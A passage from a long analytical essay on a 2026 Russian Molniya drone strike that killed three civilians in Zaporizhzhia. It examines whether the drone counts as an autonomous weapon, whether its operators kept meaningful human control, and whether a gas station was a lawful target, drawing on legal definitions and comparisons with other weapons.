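The lack of a pilot may still have mattered, because a person watching the camera picture would have seen an apartment building coming and might have steered round it. But radio links to Molniyas have tended to drop at low altitude, so a pilot might also have lost the picture, and piloted drones hit walls too. It is therefore hard to say how much the lack of a pilot added to the risk. A drone flying only to coordinates could have made the same error, so letting the drone choose an object may have added no risk on this flight.

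The detector might also have mistaken something on or near the wall for a tank, although no account suggests this. The crash would then have been an error in choosing the target. Observers on the ground could hardly tell, because they see where a drone hits but not what its software has labelled. The Russian crews have the same difficulty. Their drones transmit nothing and usually destroy themselves, so the crews must learn the result from other drones or from Ukrainian reports. If they are looking for the system's mistakes, they may know that this drone missed the gas station but not which part of the system failed.

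## Was it an autonomous weapon, and what was new about it?

The Molniya sent to the gas station was probably an autonomous weapon under the main definitions in use, if Ukrainian officials have described its code correctly. These definitions depend on whether a person or the machine selects the individual target. They do not require the machine to choose its own mission, and some weapons that meet them are decades old.

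### The definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, though Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the meaning of "appropriate" is somewhat ambiguous.

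The Molniya fits the directive's description of an autonomous weapon, since nobody could intervene after launch and the software was to select the tank. But a Russian officer could argue that it was semi-autonomous. The directive counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only targets an operator has selected will come into the sensor's view. The drone would be much like such a munition if the operators knew that the station had two gas tanks, wanted to destroy either one, and had checked that nothing nearby looked similar. Nobody has reported that they checked, and if the flights were tests to find the system's mistakes, the operators would have had little reason to be confident about what it would hit.

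The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses almost the same words. According to the ICRC, a person launches the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

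This definition closely fits the Molniya as Ukrainians understand it. The profile was the learned appearance of its target class, and the operators knew where it would strike only to within the size of a gas station. But the definition is broad enough to also cover a landmine, which strikes when something matches a profile that is just a weight on a plate.

The newest definition comes from a group of governmental experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage targets "in a way that results in loss of life" without its human operator intervening, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous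 Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari. Russia took part and later welcomed the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained before the adoption how to read this. An automatic United Nations transcript records him saying, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered and rejected judging a system by its purpose or primary function. On this reading, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon if it could have selected a tank and attacked it, even though it crashed, perhaps before its software had selected anything.

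It also doesn't matter much that the drone was looking for tanks rather than people. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a lethal system still fits the characterisation when used only to damage or destroy objects. The final paragraph has a provision on the same point, which the chair told delegations to read together with the main sentence.

The hardest question for the Molniya is what counts as a human choice of target. Under paragraph 25, a system remains an autonomous weapon even if a person has set a range of possible targets or their characteristics. It is not an autonomous weapon if the people behind the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets".

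The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations spent much of the last week arguing about that phrase. Bangladesh feared that a "specific group" would let a machine pick its own targets within a broad category, and preferred "group of specific targets". Mexico wanted to delete "group of" for much the same reason. Ireland worried instead that a person's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon operates. The chair proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement, mainly to address weapons that lie dormant for long periods.

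The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" but recorded that it covers a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular military formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterisation.

Propane tanks are a class, but "the propane tanks at this gas station" is somewhere between a class and a specific group. If the operators identified those tanks in advance, they arguably determined a specific group. If they sent the drone to the station to look for anything resembling a tank, they set a class and limited it to one location. The drone was reportedly trained on kinds of target, which supports the second reading, so paragraph 25 probably covers the drone, though a lawyer could dispute this.

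Sari's main criticism is that the paragraph may cover too much. He argues that in a network of sensors and launchers, a component could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it might contribute to an attack. Czechia was concerned that the text could cover missile defences. Neither problem applies to the Molniya, which carried its camera, computer and explosive in a single airframe.

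### Was it "fully" autonomous?

Meduza and Semafor both used the phrase "fully autonomous" in their headlines about the strike, Semafor's being *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). But people had already chosen the gas station, the route and the target class, and a drone that can only choose among a few tanks at that station doesn't seem fully autonomous.

The objection is right about the flight, but it does not rule out calling the drone an autonomous weapon. People decide where to send every weapon discussed below, and most of those weapons can recognise only what people have prepared them to recognise. If that were enough to disqualify them, states would have almost no autonomous weapons to negotiate about.

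Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, replies to this kind of objection by pointing out that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Most definitions draw this distinction, but it leaves out the station, which the operators also selected. The software, as far as anyone knows, didn't select a victim either.

The word "fully" is therefore best avoided, because readers are likely to take it to mean that the drone decided to attack a gas station. It is accurate if it means that no person could intervene after launch, but that is also true of many missiles that do not select targets.

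### Other weapons that find their targets

A missile sent to coordinates hits the point people chose, whatever is there, even if it flies for an hour without any contact with its crew. With last-mile guidance, a pilot chooses during the flight which object to hit. Meduza reports that until now, machine vision had been used on a large scale only in the final approach.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article calling for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, the Harpy compares each radar signal it detects with a database and attacks the radar if the signal is not friendly. It cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a hospital. The crew picks the area and the kind of target, and the machine picks the radar,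 which is the same division as in the Ukrainian account of the Molniya.

The British Brimstone missile can work in a similar way over a much shorter time. A crew can fire several towards an area where it expects enemy armour. Each missile uses its own radar to search for shapes that match armoured vehicles, and it ignores anything outside the area. A later version also lets a person mark the individual target with a laser, which is closer to last-mile guidance.

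The Kargu-2 case is more contested. This small Turkish quadcopter appeared in Libya in 2020, in fighting against the rebel commander Khalifa Haftar's forces. The Signal's *Terminators* calls it the first known case of such weapons being sent to track and kill people. It relies on a 2021 report by UN experts, who wrote that the weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

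That sentence describes how someone had programmed the drones. The UN experts did not document a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 selected a person, or name anyone it had killed that way. STM, the manufacturer, said afterwards that an operator must approve an attack. STM had an obvious interest in making that claim, but the UN report gives too little detail to refute it, so Libya is only a possible first case.

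Russia's V2U is the drone most closely related to the Molniya. The V2U's software selected targets on some test flights but not on others. In early July, Beskrestnov wrote that Russia was using the V2U "to train its neural network", according to DroneXL. If he is right, the Molniya may use software that Russia developed on the V2U, and it would make sense to treat the two drones as one programme. DroneXL also reports that a version of the Shahed attack drone has the same Nvidia module, though that module could be there only for navigation.

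### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons too, and one test probably killed people two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported the test on 10 June, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said it took place in 2024.

Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator Mode". Smith explains in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that in this mode the onboard software searched for targets inside a defined area. There was no video and no way to contact the drones. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

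Piloted drones later flew over to check the results and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. One academic told New Scientist that this suggested keeping people involved had proved more effective militarily. There could be other reasons, including Ukraine's own rules.

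Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls this, if true, the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine killed someone on a decision it made entirely on its own. Manufacturers rarely admit such a thing, which makes the account more credible. But the manufacturer was also promoting his technology at a press event, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The drones sent back no pictures, so the later flight could show who had died but not what the software had detected. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, includes wreckage and apparently readable code, but no admission from the side that launched the drone.

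According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. The August article in Small Wars Journal describes the ban more broadly, as covering any use of AI in the final stage of interception.

Whether the ban covers only people also matters for a second set of tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister (not the Ivan Fedorov who heads the Zaporizhzhia region), said Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. If it does, trials against equipment or buildings could be consistent with the ban. Meduza writes that nobody has reported any deaths from these trials, and the types of target are not public.

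The table compares these weapons with the Molniya. The entries for the missile, Harpy, Brimstone and Kargu-2 are approximate because ranges and flight times differ between versions.

| Weapon | Size of area | Time in flight | Target class | Who or what picks the object | Can a person call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile sent to coordinates | A single point | Minutes to hours | None | People | Usually not |
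| Drone with last-mile guidance | What the pilot's camera shows | Minutes, with software steering at the end | None needed | Pilot | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Harpy | Large area set before launch | Hours | Radars not listed as friendly | Software | Not in the original version |
| Brimstone fired into an area | Limited area set before firing | Up to a few minutes | Armoured vehicles | Software | No |
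| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | About half an hour at most | Haftar's forces | Disputed | Unknown |
| V2U | Around a programmed destination | Not public | Gas stations, according to Kharkiv's mayor | A person on some flights, software on others | Possibly, over the mobile network |
| Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Defined area, size not public | Not public | Everything found there, according to the maker | Software | Not after the switch |
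| Ukrainian trials in Crimea | Not public | Not public | Not public | Software | Not public |
| Molniya, 6 July 2026 | Surroundings of one gas station | Probably over nine minutes | Probably propane tanks | Left to software | No known way |

The Molniya's operators gave it a smaller area to search than a Harpy's crew does. A Harpy may spend hours over an area where its crew doesn't know how many radars there are, while the Molniya would have had a few seconds to look at one gas station. If autonomy meant how much a machine is free to decide, the Harpy, the older weapon, would be more autonomous. Nobody could call the Molniya off, but that wasn't unusual either.

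### What was actually a first

Whether the strike was a "first" depends heavily on how the claim is qualified. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) limits the claim to civilians and to Russian drones, as does the Tom's Hardware headline about the strike. Bondar, the Washington analyst, drew similar limits. The claim is probably true with those limits.

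If the claim is widened beyond civilians, the first case was the test near Bakhmut, or possibly the fighting in Libya. The August article in Small Wars Journal suggests that the Bakhmut test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. That is hard to reconcile with the UN experts' 2021 report on Libya, unless a person approved the Kargu-2's attacks there. A claim about civilians that did not mention AI would be wrong if landmines count as autonomous weapons, since mines have killed civilians for generations.

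The word "documented" matters because earlier deaths could have gone unrecognised. Drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, according to the same article. The V2U is one reason to take this possibility seriously. If the mayor of Kharkiv was right that V2Us were attacking his city's gas stations in early May, Russia had already sent drones trained to recognise a class of target into a large city two months before Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy died.

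The 6 July strike therefore appears new mainly in its documented civilian victims and the type of drone that killed them. A Brimstone missile costs roughly £100,000, and air forces buy such missiles in limited numbers. The Molniya is a cheap drone that Russia already builds in volume, and adding a module that costs a few hundred dollars was apparently enough to let it choose a target.

The Molniya's use of a target class learned from pictures is also a real change from the Harpy and Brimstone, even if the V2U had it first. A Harpy needs a radar signal, and Brimstone was built around the radar shapes of armoured vehicles. Engineers would have to give a Harpy a different sensor to make it find targets that don't transmit. A Russian unit could give the Molniya a new target class by training its detector on other pictures, without changing the camera or computer.

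## Did the operators have meaningful human control?

The operators probably did not have meaningful human control under most accounts of what the phrase requires, although they had more control than talk of a machine acting alone suggests. Meaningful human control is a disputed standard for how much and what kind of human control over the use of force is enough. The operators met some of the proposed conditions by choosing one gas station and a narrow target class. The strongest point against them is that they seem to have sent a weapon they were still testing into a city they could not see.

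### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. British ministers were then promising that weapons would always stay under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's doctrine was less clear. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", which would be lawful if the system could apply the laws of war.

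Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked for a firmer commitment, to meaningful human control over each individual attack. The people planning the attack would need adequate information about the target area, why a specific object had been suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people responsible would have to be accountable for the outcome. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

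Article 36 also wrote in its 2013 paper that a person would always set some parameters for a fully autonomous weapon's mission, but that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". This answers the most obvious defence of the Molniya's operators, which is that they set the destination and the target class.

By May 2014, "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the CCW talks, but it had no agreed meaning. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. An Asia Times commentary on the Zaporizhzhia strike similarly treats full autonomy and the loss of meaningful control as one development. But it takes a further argument to show that people have too little control when they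 let software choose which object to strike. The commentary also describes AI as deciding "where and when to strike", although the operators chose the station and the launch time.

### What the main accounts require

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already used and asked what control over them consisted of. They found three elements:

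- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

A month later their think tank, CNAS (2015), specified in a statement that the testing should take place in a realistic operating environment.

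The list does not include seeing the target. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile, but in their view the pilot has meaningful control. The example only partly supports the claim that the Molniya's operators had meaningful control, because the pilot has current information about one particular aircraft and has chosen to fire at it.

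The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) give a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a fact gives those people a reason to hold back, the system's behaviour should change when that fact changes. Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects.

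Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the tracking condition in terms of the *relevant moral* reasons, so the risk to bystanders counts whether or not the commander cared about it. If only the operators' own reasons counted, a commander who did not care about bystanders would, oddly, have perfect control over a drone that ignored them. The moral requirement makes the condition more demanding than control in the everyday sense, and a Russian officer might fairly object that it builds good conduct into the definition.

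In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) described three kinds of practical measures that armed forces could use to keep weapons under human control. People can limit the weapon's types of target, range, operating time and effects, and include a way to switch it off. They can limit the environment, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. The combination can vary, so a navy might accept a broader target class on the open sea than an army would in a town.

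The US government avoids the phrase "meaningful human control", and its directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, American officials called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. Fortune (2016) reported that Human Rights Watch objected to the wording, which Israel also favoured, because it could confine human judgment to the design and deployment stages. People exercised judgment over the Molniya only at those two stages.

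The US wording is slightly stricter than that suggests. Under Directive 3000.09, weapons should also be tested realistically, and a weapon that cannot stay within its operators' limits on time and place should end the attack or request further instructions. The directive does not bind Russia, but it is a useful comparison because it comes from a government that wants to keep autonomous weapons available.

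The table applies these accounts to the strike. The verdicts assume that Ukrainian officials have described the drone correctly.

| Account | Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Information on the area, the specific object and the effects | Not met | Nobody on the ground could learn what the software had picked, or why |
| Article 36 | A positive human action starts the attack | Met | A crew launched the drone |
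| Article 36 | Accountability for the outcome | Unknown | No published account names the crew or its commander |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decision | Unknown | The launch was deliberate, but what the crew knew is not public |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough information to ensure lawfulness | Unknown | Depends on what the crew had seen of the station, and when |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Design, testing and training | Not met, if the flight was a test | The operators would still have been learning how the drone fails |
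| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracking | Not met | The drone did not get round a building, and nobody has reported that it could respond to people |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing | Probably met for the crash, unknown for the object choice | Anyone who built or flew the drone could foresee a collision, but perhaps not what it would select |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Limits on target type, area, time and effects | Met | One station, probably one kind of object, a short flight and a small charge |
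| SIPRI and ICRC | A means of switching the weapon off | Unknown | The crew had no known way, but the software may have had a rule for giving up |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Limits on the environment | Not met | The drone flew into an inhabited city in the morning |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Human supervision | Not met | The drone had no link to its crew |
| US directive | Appropriate level of human judgment | Unknown | The phrase sets no fixed minimum |

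Counting the verdicts would be misleading because several conditions overlap. The missing radio link alone accounts for two of the failures. The crash is directly relevant only to the tracking condition. The other conditions concern what the operators knew and could do, and their verdicts would have been the same if the drone had hit a tank and hurt nobody.

Many verdicts are "unknown" partly because evidence is missing and partly because the standard is unclear. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's university, supports requiring meaningful human control but calls the standard useless, and potentially harmful, until it is refined. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, describes how widely interpretations of the standard differ. Some campaigners take the phrase to mean that a person fires the weapon. Others say that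 everyone who develops and deploys the weapon shares control, including an engineer who codes a targeting function. Under the second reading, the people who trained the Molniya's detector exercised some control over an attack they may not have known about.

### The case that control was sufficient

The operators' best defence begins with how little they left to the machine. They sent one drone to one gas station, on a flight of perhaps ten minutes, to look for what was probably one kind of object. The drone could attack only once. Horowitz elsewhere divides autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems, and the Molniya is a munition. Article 36 was particularly worried about weapons that carry out repeated attacks, each needing fresh consideration, but it accepted that one attack may cover several objects. Two tanks on the same forecourt could easily fall within one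 attack.

It is also not unusual for a crew to lose sight of its weapon. Soldiers who fire a missile at coordinates usually cannot see the target or call the missile off, yet few people conclude that they lack meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre argued in Just Security that a definition must fail to capture what is new about autonomy if it excludes many weapons that forces have used without controversy for decades. A definition that excludes the Molniya because nobody could watch it or stop it would also exclude most long-range artillery.

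Letting the drone choose the object it hits could even give the operators more control over where the explosive goes off. When the coordinates are slightly off, a drone that can find the tank carries out their intention better than one that cannot. Kramer reports that some experts would go further and require weapons to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the software responding to more than the target. A drone that recognises only tanks will hit the tank more often, even when there are people standing beside it.

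The case is quite strong as a defence of the object choice alone. If the operators knew of two tanks and were content to destroy either, it is hard to identify any important decision they gave up by letting software pick one.

### The case that it was not

The comparison with artillery fails because artillery has already been tested. Gunners cannot see where a shell will land, but they have firing tables, compiled from many test shots, that show how widely shells scatter at a given range. They can therefore judge before firing whether a shell is likely to hit the house next to the target. A crew trying out a new guidance system has no such table, and if Colonel Minaiev is right that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes, the flights were meant to produce one.

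Article 36 made a related point in 2013 about older weapons that fire automatically, such as ship-mounted systems that shoot down missiles. It wrote that the argument for their lawful use depends on the operator both understanding how the sensor behaves and controlling where or for how long it works. It criticised British doctrine for giving no guidance on how to set such limits. The Molniya's operators had a good deal of this control, but they probably understood little about how the sensor behaved. That understanding matters more in a place where the sensor could get many things wrong.

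Russia could have tested the drone realistically without flying live explosive over people's homes. It could have flown the same airframe, camera and computer without a charge, or over one of the many ruined towns it controls, and learned most of what it wanted to know about how the drone finds tanks and gets past buildings. This answers a defender who might argue that every weapon needs a first flight in realistic conditions and that CNAS itself asked for realistic testing.

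Machine learning makes testing more important because nobody can work out what a detector will do by reading its code. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls many AI-enabled weapons black boxes and stresses their ability to adapt in real time. The Molniya was probably closer to a black box than to a weapon that adapts in flight. Programs such as YOLOv5 normally stop learning once training ends, so the drone should have responded to the same picture in the same way on every flight. With enough flights, its operators could have learned how it would respond.

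The other main argument against the operators concerns where the strike took place. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to cause errors. He argues that soldiers on a city street have to infer people's intentions from their behavior, and that software that compares pixels with learned patterns cannot do this. He calls this difference the judgment gap.

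Ramos is writing about close combat, in which soldiers must tell fighters from civilians. Recognising a propane tank takes much less judgment, because a tank has no intentions. But noticing that a family has just parked beside the tank also takes judgment, and his argument applies fully there.

### Before launch or at the moment of attack

Much of the disagreement is about when people need to have control. The operators have a fair case that their control was meaningful if control before launch can be enough, but no case if someone must have control when the weapon strikes.

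A decision made before launch is worth less the faster the scene changes. An ammunition depot in an empty field will look much the same ten minutes later, but a gas station will not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car pulls in every three minutes on average and stays for five. The forecourt will then hold about 1.7 cars on average (5 ÷ 3). A crew that watched for an hour before launch would know this average quite well, but after a nine-minute flight, every car in its last picture would have left and other people would have arrived.

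So the crew could know roughly how many people such an attack endangers on average, and could decide not to launch for that reason. They could not wait for the forecourt to empty or turn the drone away from a full one. Planning gives people control over the general risk, but only a person or software responding during the attack can take account of the particular people there.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, would reserve three roles for people: "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor". A fail-safe actor can keep a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Nobody could do this once the Molniya had taken off. The other two roles are compatible with control before launch, because a commander who orders a flight can make a moral decision about it and answer for it afterwards.

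An off switch alone would not have given the crew meaningful control, because they could not see what the drone was doing and would not have known when to press it. AInauten's *The three words that will decide whether robots can kill people* (2026), a news digest's entry on a Vox article about the strike, recommends that developers document how autonomous a system is and "keep a hard off switch". Holland Michel objects that under current proposals, armed forces could install every means of intervening and never use them. He suggests "mindful" control, in which the user is present, attentive and deliberating. For example, a weapon's interface could make the user check through other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an autonomous attack.

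Mindful control doesn't fit the Molniya well because no user was present at the end of the flight. It works better as a set of questions for investigators, a use Holland Michel also proposes. Investigators could ask whether the user was attentive and whether the user trusted the AI uncritically. In this case, they would have to put those questions to whoever planned the route and approved the launch.

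### What would settle it

Some of the missing facts would matter much more than others:

- **The record of earlier flights.** If dozens of these drones had already crossed built-up areas and the crew knew how often they crashed, Horowitz and Scharre's testing condition might be met after all. If nobody had kept count, it would plainly not be.
- **What the crew had seen of the station.** Recent pictures showing two tanks would support the claim that people had in effect chosen the target. A name and a set of coordinates would not.
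- **How the planners chose the route.** This bears most directly on the three deaths. A planner who knew that the route ran close to an apartment building, and that the drone might not avoid it, controlled the risk and accepted it. One who assumed that the software would cope had handed over more than the choice of a tank.
- **Any rule for giving up.** Software that broke off when it detected people, or when it found no tank, would weaken the finding that the drone failed the tracking condition.

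Ukrainian investigators could establish the last of these from the code, and perhaps the route too if the module stored it. The rest would have to come from the Russian side.

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish two schools of thought about why meaningful human control matters. The first sees it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing laws of war. On this view, a good enough test record could show that the Molniya's operators had meaningful control. The second treats control as a separate requirement, so a weapon can be illegal for lack of it even if it never breaks another rule. Someone who holds this view would object to the flight however well the drone had performed.

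### People in control who kill civilians

A different challenge comes from Kherson, another city in southern Ukraine, where people have used very close control over drones to kill civilians. From July 2024, Russian pilots across the Dnipro river hunted residents who were walking, cycling, driving or waiting for a bus. They had killed nearly 150 people by May 2025, according to *They are hunting us*, a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, and it established the location of 124 of the videos.

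Most attacks took place in daylight. The videos, many of them from the drones' own cameras, show that the pilots had a clear view of people who were visibly civilians and struck them anyway. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and the war crime of attacking civilians. It also investigated Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in the province, but could not corroborate them because Russia did not cooperate. Human Rights Watch separately documented the same kinds of attack and cites city figures of at least 30 civilians killed and 483 injured between May and mid-December 2024.

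These pilots would pass nearly every test in the table. They had a live picture, chose each victim, could break off the attack until the last moment and understood their drones well. An August post on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole (2026) describes an attack on Yuriy, a 52-year-old vegetable seller who held up a handful of garlic to a drone's camera to show that he was harmless. The pilot attacked him anyway, and Yuriy survived with concussion and shrapnel wounds. The post concludes that human control "supplied the intent for the crime rather than preventing it".

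Supporters of a treaty can reply that human control is necessary but not sufficient. Brakes do not stop a driver who means to run someone over, but that is no reason to sell cars without them. The post accepts a version of this reply, that human atrocities are a reason not to give the same discretion to machines that nobody can prosecute. It objects that negotiators expect too much from one principle.

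The reply seems right, but "necessary" needs some care, because human control does not guarantee fewer mistakes. On some tasks a machine may well make fewer errors than an officer twenty hours into a firefight. In Afghanistan in 2009 Ramos, then leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all supported the same conclusion. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in his information might have changed the outcome.

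Human control is more reliable at connecting an attack to a person. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. The Kherson pilots did not accept responsibility, but their camera feeds showed what they had seen before they struck, and channels linked to their units published the videos, which made it possible to prove intent. The Molniya transmitted no pictures, so even if its operators had wanted to kill civilians on 6 July, no footage would show it. They could call the deaths an accident, and that might be true.

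A drone that recognises only propane tanks cannot decide to chase a man with a handful of garlic, as a cruel pilot could, but that protection depends on people choosing tanks as the target class. An object detector can learn to find pedestrians at least as easily, since VisDrone and other public collections contain many thousands of labelled examples. Commanders who wanted the Kherson attacks could use software to carry out the same kind of attack, with no pilot who might refuse.

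The Kherson cases mean that better control would not by itself have made the attack on the gas station lawful. A pilot with a perfect camera picture, a well-tested drone and a working radio link could have steered around the apartment building and into a propane tank beside a customer. Whether the tank was a lawful target depends on what the station was being used for.

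## Was a gas station a lawful target?

The gas station was probably not a lawful target. A station that supplies an army can become one. Ukrainian soldiers seem to buy fuel at commercial stations, but nobody has published evidence that this one was supplying them on 6 July. If it was an ordinary city station, the operators broke the rule of distinction by sending a drone to attack it, no matter how well the software could recognise a propane tank.

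### The legal test

The rule of distinction is in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, even partly, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

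Any object that is not a military objective is a civilian object. An artillery piece is military by nature because it was built for military use. A gas station is not, so its status depends on its use or its purpose, meaning its intended use. That status can change, and a station that fueled army trucks in May may be a civilian object again by July.

Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy is not making military use of an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school. In *Tarptautinės (humanitarinės) teisės taikymas autonominėms ginklų sistemoms*, Stankevičiūtė and Romanovska (2025), two law students at Vilnius University, read the presumption as covering civilian objects in general. On that reading it covers a gas station, so attackers need some positive reason to think that the army is using it.

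The protocol binds both countries. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1989 and Russia took over its obligations, and Ukraine ratified it in 1990. In 2019 Russia withdrew its acceptance of the protocol's fact-finding commission but remained a party. Leaving the treaty would not have changed much here, because the definition of a military objective is also customary law that binds every state, as Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Definition of military objectives* explains.

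### Was the army using the station?

Russia has given a military reason for the campaign in general. Its Defence Ministry claimed some of the June strikes on gas stations and said they were meant to disrupt Ukrainian military logistics, according to Meduza's *Russia is striking Ukrainian gas stations daily* (2026). Балакирев's *Российская армия уничтожила АЗС и цистерны с топливом для ВСУ* (2026) reports that on 7 July, the day after the three deaths, the ministry released footage of strikes on stations and fuel tanks in seven places and said Ukrainian units had been actively using them. The city of Zaporizhzhia was not one of the seven. The ministry made a similar claim on 25 July about stations it said were refuelling army vehicles, according to RT's *ВС России ударили по АЗС, используемым для заправки техники ВСУ* (2026).

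The commentator Alexey Leonkov made the broader argument to the Russian state outlet Sputnik that filling stations are legitimate targets because Ukraine's army relies on civilian equipment for its supplies (*Russia Starves Ukrainian Army of Fuel With New Tactic*, 2026). But Article 52 requires facts about the particular object. An army's general reliance on civilian suppliers does not make all of them military objectives, just as a supermarket does not become one because soldiers buy food there.

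Ukrainians disagree about how much the army uses commercial stations. Vitalii Kim, who heads the Mykolaiv region, says the army has separate fuel channels and does not refuel at commercial stations at all, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bombs Ukrainian gas stations to get smoke for its TV*. Beskrestnov said much the same in early July. But the defence analyst Viktor Kevliuk told the Kyiv Independent that the military's own depots and stations cannot meet its full demand, and that soldiers fill light vehicles and generators at commercial ones. Kevliuk is more believable because his account is more specific and doesn't help Ukraine's case.

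Kevliuk also named Zaporizhzhia among the regions where fuel shortages were affecting both soldiers and civilians. Soldiers were therefore quite likely buying fuel somewhere in the city, which lies close to the front. Pictures of army vehicles regularly refuelling at this station, or a contract for it to supply a military unit, would be good evidence that they were buying it there, but neither has appeared.

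The operators may have had intelligence that Russia has not published. Lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers knew, or should have known, when they decided on it, so a lack of public evidence does not prove a breach. But Russia has an obvious interest in publishing such evidence if it exists, and claims of military use are easy to make without any. *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* (Krikunenko, 2026) describes how, after a drone chased the vegetable seller in Kherson, Russian channels alleged without proof that his vehicle carried "dual-use goods".

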